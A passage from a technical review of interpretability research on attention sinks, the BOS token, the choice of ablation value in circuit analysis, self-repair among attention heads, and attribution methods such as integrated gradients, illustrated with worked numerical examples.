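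Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's activations when they left out the BOS token, but this may simply be because removing the token breaks the model. In one of the small models they trained with a BOS token always at the start, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a BOS token at the start formed sinks at the first token in about 65% of heads and reached a loss of about 2.7. Apparently, models don't need the BOS token unless training has made them depend on it.

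They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Models trained with a context length of 128 had practically no sinks, while those trained with longer contexts had many, though their losses were comparable. In the Llama 3.1 family, they found that the share of heads that give the BOS token at least 80% of their attention on average rises from 46.0% in the 8B model to 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model.

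Both trends fit the over-mixing account, but the no-op explanation could predict them too. A head processing a longer text has more irrelevant tokens to keep out of its output, and a larger model may have more specialised heads that are rarely needed. An earlier result also counts against the over-mixing account. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model only on predictions with a long context, few sinks formed and perplexity did not get worse, so long contexts alone don't make sinks necessary.

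If Barbero and colleagues are right, zeroing a no-op head can fail to reveal what it contributes, and blocking its attention to the sink could harm the model, as it did in the vision models.

### From vision models to language models

The causal mask is the main reason to be cautious about applying the vision results to language models. Any patch in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image, so a sink there can collect information from all of it and pass it to every other patch. In a language model, the BOS token can attend only to itself, and a sink at a later full stop can collect information only from the text up to that point.

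In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the first token can carry such information. They used four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and two models on text alone. At one layer, while the model processed the prompt, they let the first token attend to the entire prompt and kept the usual mask everywhere else. They then tried to identify which of 500 inputs the first token's vector came from. Accuracy peaked at about 68% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

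Without retraining the models, Zhu and colleagues raised average scores by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points on four image benchmarks, compared with the same prompts and the normal mask. On four text benchmarks, average scores rose by 4.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.8 for Gemma 3 12B. They chose a different layer for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the questions. Attention to the first token also fell in every setting they measured, by 2 to 52 points.

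This suggests that later layers can use information at the first token if it is available to them. It also counts against a strong version of the over-mixing account, in which a weaker sink and more mixing should make the model worse. But the experiment shows only what a sink could carry, and sinks in unmodified language models may not carry the same information.

The broadcast sinks in trained vision models mostly send the same vector for every image. A BOS token can do the same for every text, and the constant vectors that Sun, Chen and colleagues found in Llama 2 are a likely example. In this respect, the vision results may transfer to language models better than the causal mask suggests.

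The effect of gates seems less likely to transfer to language models. Gates raised the total number of sinks in the vision models from 0.45 to 3.88 per image, but they removed most of the sinks in the language models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. But the language-model count covered only sinks at the first token, so the gated models could have developed broadcast sinks at other positions.

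## How the choice of ablation value changes circuit findings

Ablating a component means replacing its output, and each of the four usual replacements gives "absent" a different meaning. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, as if the component did not exist. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, so the component keeps adding what it usually adds but no longer responds to the input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, often a prompt that differs from the original in one detail. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, uses the constant that gives the model the lowest loss.

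### A head that writes 5 plus or minus 1

Suppose a head outputs 6 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 4 when it is plural, and singular and plural subjects are equally common. A later layer takes this value, $x$, and gives the singular verb a probability of $\sigma(2(x-5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The resample row in the table uses the head's output on a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number.

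| Ablation | Number the later layer reads | Probability of the right verb, singular subject | Probability of the right verb, plural subject | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Zero | 0 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Mean ablation removes only the signal, which leaves the model with no information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Zero ablation also removes the constant, so the later layer receives an input far outside its usual range and the model predicts a plural verb with near certainty for every subject. Accuracy is about 50% in both cases, but the loss is seven times as high with zero ablation. Resample ablation replaces the right signal with a wrong one, so the model gives the wrong verb a higher probability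 every time.

In terms of the earlier split into a mean $m$ and a deviation $d(x)$, zero ablation changes the output by $-(m + d(x))$ and mean ablation by $-d(x)$. Resampling from another input $x'$ changes it by $d(x') - d(x)$, because the mean is part of both outputs and cancels. If $V$ is the average squared length of $d(x)$, and $x'$ is a random draw from the reference set, the average squared size of the change is

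$$\text{zero: } \lVert m \rVert^2 + V, \qquad \text{mean: } V, \qquad \text{resample: } 2V.$$

In the example, these are 26, 1 and 2. Mean and resample ablation cannot detect a constant that the whole reference set shares, however much the model depends on it.

The optimal constant equals the mean here only because singular and plural subjects are equally common. If nine subjects in ten were singular, the mean would be 5.8, but the optimal constant would be about 6.1, which makes the model assign 90% probability to a singular verb. Optimal ablation can therefore choose a replacement that helps the model guess well.

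### The case for each value

Zero ablation needs no reference inputs and shows the effect of deleting a component, which is why Park and colleagues use it. The usual objection is that zero is an arbitrary value. Li and Subramani point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the rest of the network. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues add in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that zeros can push activations far outside their normal distribution, which causes damage unrelated to the component's role.

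Researchers often try to correct for this by ablating random components too. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, zeroed groups of heads that tended to attend to the same inputs, then did the same to random groups of equal size for comparison. In OLMo 1B, zeroing one group of five first-layer heads raised the loss on a copying task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random groups from that layer. The intact model got only 1% of these answers right, so it is hard to say what ability the heads support. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, zeroing a group found in a similar way lowered the loss.

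Random controls account for the damage that removing any heads would cause, but controls with the same number of heads can have mean outputs of a different size. Zeroing a group that adds a large constant may therefore do more damage than zeroing the controls, even if the group carries no information about the task. This matters for another of Xu's findings, about heads that attend to the BOS token. In two models, zeroing these heads was already damaging about 2 billion training tokens before their attention pattern formed. Xu concludes that the function came before the pattern. But the heads may only have been adding a constant that other components relied on, and mean ablation at the same checkpoints would help test this.

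Scaling a head's output is ambiguous in the same way, because it changes both the mean and the deviation from it. When Park and colleagues halved the outputs of certain heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the model's score rose from 56 to 63 on one benchmark and fell from 13.3 to 3.3 on the AIME 2024 competition. They interpret this as a trade-off between skills, but AIME has only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to three fewer correct answers.

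Mean ablation usually keeps activations closer to their normal range than zero ablation does, but the mean may not be an output the component ever produces. For example, if the outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre. The prompts used to compute the mean also determine what counts as constant. If a head adds the same vector on every arithmetic prompt, mean ablation preserves that vector when the mean is taken over arithmetic prompts, but removes most of it when the mean is taken over web text.

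Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one it produced on another prompt. Researchers can test a narrow question by choosing two prompts that differ only in the information of interest, but anything the prompts have in common stays in place. Resampling can also add activity by switching on a head that is dormant on the original prompt but active on the other one.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so a researcher can't blame a large effect on a badly chosen constant. However, it requires a separate optimisation for each component or group the researcher wants to test.

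### Blocking attention to a sink

The point in the head's computation where a researcher ablates an attention sink also matters. In the earlier softmax example, a sink with a value vector of zero kept the head's output close to zero until a trigger raised another token's score. A researcher could remove the sink before the softmax by masking its score, or after the softmax by setting its attention weight to zero.

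| Change | Length of output without the trigger | Length of output with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Set the sink's weight to zero after the softmax | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Mask the sink's score before the softmax | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Setting the sink's attention weight to zero after the softmax has no effect, because the sink contributed nothing to the head's output. Masking the sink's score before the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one, so the head activates even without the trigger.

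For a sink with a value vector of zero, masking multiplies the head's output by $1/g$, where $g$ is the share of attention that the other tokens had before. This factor is about 135 without the trigger and 1.02 with it, so the intervention disturbs the head most at the positions where its output had been close to zero. If the model then fails, the failure shows that the model needed the head's output to stay small there, not whether the sink held useful information. This happened in Fesser and colleagues' no-op model, where blocking attention to the sink did far more harm than zeroing the sink's value vector.

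Ablating a head's whole output avoids renormalisation because the softmax has already run. Deleting the BOS token from the text causes renormalisation and affects every head in the model at once.

### Self-repair in the indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They used mean ablation to trace this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups, which form the best-known circuit in a language model. Three of these heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output.

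Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing the name movers does much less damage than expected. It changes the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from a normal value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for the loss, an example of self-repair. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

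In the simplest case, a backup head writes the correct name only if no earlier head has done so. Ablating either the main head or the backup alone leaves the answer correct, so each has a measured effect of zero, but ablating both makes the answer wrong. The backup also outputs zero in the intact model, so it looks like a head with no function.

Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen. They construct a model in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when ablated alone. To separate such components, they first remove a chosen set $S$ of main heads and then ablate each remaining component $u$ in turn. The score is

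$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present}),$$

where $E$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output. With the name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup had a higher score than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best of the compared attribution methods that used only the intact model managed 66.5%.

They also checked that the backups were not just reacting to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal harmed the task and shifted the output. With these sets as $S$, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. This control is stronger than matching only the number of heads.

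In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the recovered heads at their outputs from the intact model. The gap between the two names then shrank sharply. Holding each head at its own normal output removes only its response to the first ablation, so the result is good evidence that these heads carry out the repair.

Some self-repair comes from normalisation, and this part can depend on the ablation value. Zeroing a head that adds a large constant shortens the stream, so normalisation scales up everything else before the next block. If the other contents already favour the right answer, this partly hides the damage. Mean ablation keeps the constant, so it doesn't cause this change. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backups stood out more clearly.

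Another way to look for redundant heads is to reverse the test by running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring one head's normal output. If two active heads can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one recovers the answer. This method can miss a dormant backup head, because its normal output is close to zero.

The indirect-object circuit also shows how much such findings depend on method. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues tried different combinations of ablation value and performance measure on the indirect-object task. Each combination identified a different, incomplete subset of the circuit's heads.

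### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a language model uses different circuits for rare and common words. In the main task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on words from four frequency bands and on a control condition that mixed all four.

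The circuit search started with every connection between components and removed those that seemed unnecessary. It tested each connection by resample ablation, using activations from a corrupted prompt in which random words replaced the repeated five words. Running the search three times for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed by frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. To test whether this mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a universal core of connections found in all five conditions and added the connections found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy (measured from 0 to 1) on that condition with the average gain on the other four.

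| Model | Resample: own condition / others | Mean: own condition / others | Zero: own condition / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
| 160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| 410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| 1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

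With resample ablation, the added connections helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own, so the apparently specialised parts were mostly general-purpose. The remaining advantage for their own condition was small (0.016 to 0.029) but statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the resampling itself, because it was not significant with mean ablation and nearly vanished with zero ablation.

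Their results give this explanation little support. In the three largest models, the advantage was two to four times as large with mean ablation as with resampling, so it may have lost significance only because the measurements were noisier. For their second task, subject-verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly warn that significance under one method but not another does not show that the methods disagree.

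Zero ablation is even less informative here. It replaced 71% to 95% of the connections with zeros, and the three largest models then got almost every answer wrong, so there was no gain to compare. In the smallest model, the extra connections lowered accuracy. Only the 160-million-parameter model allows a clean comparison, and there the advantage fell from 0.022 to about zero.

The broader conclusion, that the models use much the same mechanism for rare and common words, has better support, partly because some of the evidence does not depend on an ablation value. When Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, the four larger models predicted the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The search method can also detect real specialisation. In small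 transformers trained to answer by copying after one cue and from memory after another, the parts specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

The ablation value had a much larger effect on the universal core. In the 410-million-parameter model, the core alone had an accuracy of 0.514 with resample ablation and at most 0.005 with mean ablation. This is probably because the original and corrupted prompts have the same first 16 words. Because of the causal mask, every activation at those positions is the same in both runs, so resampling changes nothing there. Mean ablation replaces these activations with averages over many prompts, which removes the target word's identity from every connection outside the core.

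These experiments also tested sinks, heads that mostly attend to the BOS token. Removing their connections cut accuracy from 89.9% to 22.4% in the 160-million-parameter model and from 96.0% to 76.7% in the 410-million-parameter one. Removing the same number of random connections cut it further, to 0.9% and 3.4%. Resampling would not have affected heads that added the same vector on both prompts, so at least some of these heads must have responded to the difference between the prompts. They may have been active on the original prompt, or dormant on it and active on the corrupted one.

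### Circuits for different tasks

Zero and mean ablation agreed much better when Li and Subramani compared circuits for different tasks. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they picked the 10% of attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was made up of the components picked in at least half of the examples. They then repeated this with individual neurons from the feed-forward blocks.

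With an attribution method called EAP-IG, circuits were much more consistent across examples for heads and blocks than for neurons. The task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of an example's own circuit for heads and blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. This measure comes directly from the attribution scores, so it does not depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation.

Li and Subramani also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated that task's own circuit with the average fall when they ablated another task's circuit. The table gives the difference in percentage points for EAP-IG and a second attribution method, RelP.

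| Units | Attribution method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were barely specific under both zero and mean ablation. This helps rule out the explanation that zeroing another task's circuit did harm mainly by removing constant default activity that every task needs. Mean ablation would have preserved that activity, because the averages came from prompts for the task under test. It would therefore have prevented most of the harm, and the circuits would have looked much more specific. It seems that different tasks need information from many of the same components.

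The attribution method mattered more than the choice between zero and mean ablation. On a scale from 0 to 1, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits included the same 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads is an attention sink, which gives the beginning-of-text token 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. EAP-IG multiplies a gradient by the difference between a component's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, so a head with a constant output would score zero. The sink head's output therefore changed between prompts, although its attention map alone might suggest that it only adds a constant.

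### Sparse attention and smaller circuits

The choice between zero and mean would matter less if unused heads really did output zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, came close to this by giving trained models a switch for each pair of tokens. The output of a head at position $i$ becomes

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

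where $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. Further training then reduces the expected number of open connections while keeping the loss close to the original model's. The switch acts after the softmax, so closing one connection doesn't increase the weights on the others. A head can close all its connections at a position and add exactly nothing.

Draye and colleagues left only 0.22% of the connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo 7B, and the loss rose by only about 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. They then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. In the sparse models, this set had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

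Most sinks in GPT-2 must have lost their connections. On texts of 64 tokens, the causal mask allows 2,080 pairs per head. If the 0.22% refers to these pairs, the average head has fewer than five open connections, but a sink that every position attends to needs 64. At most about 10 of GPT-2's 144 heads could still have such a sink. The same calculation is inconclusive for OLMo, where a full sink needs 512 connections and the average head has about 580.

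An attention sink can also still influence the other tokens' weights after its own connection is closed. The softmax still includes every token, so a first token with a high score keeps the other weights small. The map of open connections would then omit the sink even though it still acts as a gate.

The circuits may have become smaller because the sinks disappeared. Some heads in the original models may matter only because they add a constant vector from the sink. Zeroing such a head hurts performance, so it has to stay in the circuit. If sparse training removes the constant, the head can be left out of the circuit.

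But mean ablation would also allow such heads to be left out of the original model's circuit, because it keeps their constants in place. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. The original models still needed more heads, so constants from sinks are unlikely to explain most of the difference. More likely, the penalty on connections both closed the connections to sinks and concentrated the remaining computation in fewer heads.

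Repeating the training without penalizing connections to the first token would test whether the loss of attention sinks made the circuits shrink. Sinks could then survive while other connections became sparse. If the circuits still shrank just as much, the loss of sinks could not be the cause.

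## How default activity distorts attribution scores

The attention a token gets is the attribution score that takes the least compute, but attention sinks make it misleading. Su and colleagues note that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Ranking tokens by attention would therefore put the first token at the top for almost any prompt.

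### Weighing what each token delivers

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, which gives the score $\alpha_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$. In BERT, on Wikipedia data collected by Clark and colleagues, separator tokens had large attention weights but small scores. Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Clark and colleagues had inferred from gradients that attending to a separator is a no-op, and these lengths are more direct evidence for it.

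Kobayashi and colleagues' score still leaves out direction, because it measures only the length of each attention-weighted vector. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a sink and 10% each to tokens A and B. For simplicity, let all the vectors lie along one line, with values of −0.5 for the sink, 10 for A and 4 for B. The weighted terms are −0.4, 1.0 and 0.4, which add up to an output of 1.0. The sink and B both score 0.4, although B increases the output and the sink reduces it.

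Cunningham and Muça Cirone designed their contribution weights to include direction. With $\tilde v_j = W_O v_j$, the contribution of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j).$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the vector's relative length and its alignment with the output. Contributions sum to one, and a token whose vector points against the output has a negative contribution. In the example, the contributions are −0.4 for the sink, 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. Most of the paper's results use a version in which $o_i$ is the combined output of all heads in a layer, so the contributions sum to one across all heads and tokens.

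This calculation reduced the first token's share to 0.142 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.632 to 0.243 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places, so one row may be a copying error. Positive and negative contributions also cancel in the averages, so the first token's contributions in individual heads could be larger than 0.142 suggests.

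Cunningham and Muça Cirone then measured how well each factor predicts a token's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of the variance that each factor explains on a sample of web text.

| Predictor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Alignment | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention × length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
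| Attention × alignment | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × alignment | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, an attention map is a rough guide to what each one contributes. For the first token, it is almost useless.

### A small contribution that the model needs

To test the scores, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each one and set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. A good score should rank tokens higher the more damage removing them does. Contribution weights did better than attention weights, with or without a correction for length, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

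The main tests protected sinks from removal. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention weights wrongly identify sinks as the most critical tokens. But by the standard of their own test, a ranking is good if it starts with the tokens whose removal does the most damage. The disagreement is about whether "important" means informative about the text, which sinks mostly aren't, or necessary for the model to work, which they are.

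Another of their experiments supports this. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose steadily. They explain the rise by the vector's direction. It has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' value vectors, whose similarity with one another is about 0.2. Many small attention weights on ordinary tokens would therefore add up to a drift in a shared direction, which the sink partly cancels.

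If $a$ is the sink's attention weight, $s$ its projected value vector and $w$ the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, the length of the head's output satisfies

$$\lVert o \rVert^2 = a^2\lVert s\rVert^2 + 2a(1-a)\,s\cdot w + (1-a)^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1, $s$ has length 0.5, and their dot product is −0.2. The output is shortest when the sink gets about 73% of the attention, where its length is 0.36, compared with 0.5 when the sink gets all of the attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where outputs were shortest when the sink had well under all of the attention. They attribute it to the vectors' opposing directions, but it also happens when the vectors are perpendicular, with a minimum length of 0.45 at 80% attention.

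With 73% of the attention, the sink in this example cancels about half of what the other tokens add along their shared direction. It also adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.33. Shrinking the sink's value vector removes both effects, so the rise in perplexity could come from losing the cancellation or from losing a constant that later layers rely on.

### Choosing which heads to trust

Attention weights can still be useful if researchers learn which heads to rely on. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and score a piece of text $s$ as

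$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s),$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to $s$ while the model writes its answer. They remove random pieces of text from training examples, measure how much less likely the original answer becomes, and choose the coefficients that best predict these effects. New examples then need no ablations. The method performed about as well as methods that run many ablations on every example, whereas simply averaging attention over heads was quite inaccurate in some cases. A head that spends nearly all its attention on a sink can get a coefficient near zero, and the first token does not compete with the rest when researchers score only the sentences of a supplied document.

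Changing an attention map can also have little effect on a model's answers. In some vision-language models, certain image tokens act as sinks, and earlier methods treated the attention on them as misplaced and moved it to the rest of the image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models with full attention, removing such a sink shifts its attention to the text sink rather than to the relevant part of the image. The answers stay nearly the same, but the map changes, which matters for programs that use it to crop an image or discard some of its tokens.

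### Suppressing the most-attended tokens in image generators

A diffusion transformer generates an image by starting from noise and refining it over many steps. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa tested whether the tokens that receive the most attention are necessary for generating the image. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 3, whose image positions attend both to one another and to the words of the prompt. At each step, they found the token that received the most attention in each head and masked its score before the softmax. They then compared the final image with the one the unaltered model made from the same random seed.

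In layer 12, the most-attended token received an average of 9.5% of the attention. An even spread over the more than 4,000 positions would have given it less than 0.025%. The table shows the effects of masking across 553 prompts. CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt, HPS-v2 predicts which images people would prefer, and LPIPS measures the visual difference from the original image, where 0 means no difference.

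| Tokens masked in each head | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top 1, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top 5, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

Wu and Summa treated any change in CLIP-T below 0.002 as negligible, so by this measure the images matched their prompts as well as before, although the images themselves had changed. In another test on 64 prompts, masking the most-attended token in every head of layer 12 gave an LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a random token. Masking the 10 or 50 most-attended tokens lowered HPS-v2 by 0.005 and 0.020 more, respectively, than masking random tokens did, while CLIP-T still showed no clear change.

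Attention therefore identified tokens with an unusually large effect on the image, though not on how well the image matched the prompt. The experiment is less informative about default activity. All but one of the 48,000 recorded sinks were text tokens, but Wu and Summa did not determine whether these were padding or meaningful words. They also left most layers unchanged, and automatic scores can miss errors such as a wrongly coloured object. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that it is unclear how far such findings transfer between diffusion models and image generators that work token by token.

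### Integrated gradients and the reference input

Gradient-based scores do not depend on reading attention maps, but they can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. Consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score would give $x$ no credit, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

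Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The integrated gradient for input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 evenly spaced points on the line are usually enough to approximate the integral. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference:

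$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, let $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 2), where the output is 2. With (0, 0) as the reference, the points on the line from the reference to the input are $(t, 2t)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 2t$, which averages 1, and $x_1$ changes by 1, so its score is 1. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = t$, which averages one half, and $x_2$ changes by 2, so its score is also 1.

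Suppose that $x_1$ is 1 on every input, as if it stood for a BOS token, and use (1, 0) as the reference. Then $x_1$ doesn't change along the line from the reference to the input, so its score is 0. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 1 along the whole line, so $x_2$ scores 2. Both sets of scores are complete, since the output is 0 at both references. With (0, 0), the scores explain why the output is 2 instead of its value when both inputs are absent. With (1, 0), they explain what $x_2$ added to a system in which $x_1$ is always present. An input that equals its reference always scores 0, however much the output depends on it. Here $x_1$ scores 0 even though the output would be 0 without it.

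Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that gives an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. For text, they used vectors of zeros. They acknowledged that these are not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. For a translation system, they set every token's vector to zero in the reference except those of the start and end markers, so the markers got no credit.

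*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) makes the same exception by keeping a text classifier's special tokens in the reference so that their scores stay at zero. It compares four replacements for the ordinary words: zeros, a mask token, a padding token and the average word vector.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for using the mask token as the reference input in a model trained to fill in masked words, because the model has learned to treat a mask as missing information. Models that predict the next token have no such reference, since they have not learned to treat zeros or padding that way. This is a good reason to prefer the mask where one exists, but it applies only to the reference itself. The points on the line between the reference and the actual input are mixtures of a mask and a word, which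 were not in the training data either.

A reference can also remove a score that the researcher wanted. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients within single layers, tries using the vector of the token under study as the reference, which makes that token's own score exactly zero. The method replaces this score with the token's score under a zero reference, multiplied by the other tokens' total under the new reference and divided by their total under the zero reference. If the token scored 3 under the zero reference, and the other tokens totaled 6 under that reference and 4 under the new one, the token would get 3 × 4/6 = 2. The rescaled score is a convention, and adding it means that the scores no longer sum to the difference from the chosen reference.

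### Most of the credit goes to the BOS token

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem with BOS while automating circuit descriptions. Their system traces which feed-forward neurons contributed to an output, groups those with similar roles and uses a language model to describe each group. To determine a neuron's role, it divides the neuron's activation among the input tokens.

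Arora and colleagues examined 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the texts that activated each neuron most. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. They suggest this is related to attention sinks, but did not test it. They excluded BOS from all input scores in their experiments.

The attribution rules help explain how a token with no information about the text can get so much credit. ADAG uses RelP, one of the two methods Li and Subramani compared. RelP multiplies each activation by a modified gradient. To compute this gradient, it treats the softmax weights and other nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers, passes no gradient through queries and keys, and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 2), multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input gives each variable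 2, for a total of twice the output. Halving gives each variable 1, the same as integrated gradients with a reference of zero.

These rules make the scores add up to the whole output, not to its difference from a typical output. Credit for any constant part must therefore go to some token, and if attention heads pick up a constant from the BOS token, that credit goes to BOS. For example, if a neuron gets 5 from BOS on every text and 1 from the word "Dallas" on this one, BOS gets five sixths of the credit.

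### Whether to leave the BOS token out

The argument for leaving out the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token is that it holds no information about the prompt, so its score can't explain why a neuron responded to one text and not another. A large shared BOS score also makes neurons look alike, which is a serious problem for a system that groups neurons by role. For example, if two neurons have scores of (9, 1, 0) and (9, 0, 1), where the first score is for BOS, the cosine similarity of their scores is 0.99 with BOS and 0 without it.

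ADAG also produced useful descriptions with BOS left out. On neuron groups that people had identified earlier, its descriptions of which input tokens mattered scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for an expert's. But Arora and colleagues did not run ADAG with BOS included, so we can't tell from these scores whether leaving it out helped.

One argument against the exclusion is that deleting a score is not the same as choosing a better reference. In the product example, the scores with a zero reference are 1 and 1. Deleting the first leaves the second variable with 1, but a reference of (1, 0) would give it 2. The two approaches agree when the constant is only added. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at the same input, the second variable gets 2 either way. When the constant multiplies something else, as it can in Llama's gated feed-forward blocks, deleting its score also deletes some of the credit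 due to the other tokens.

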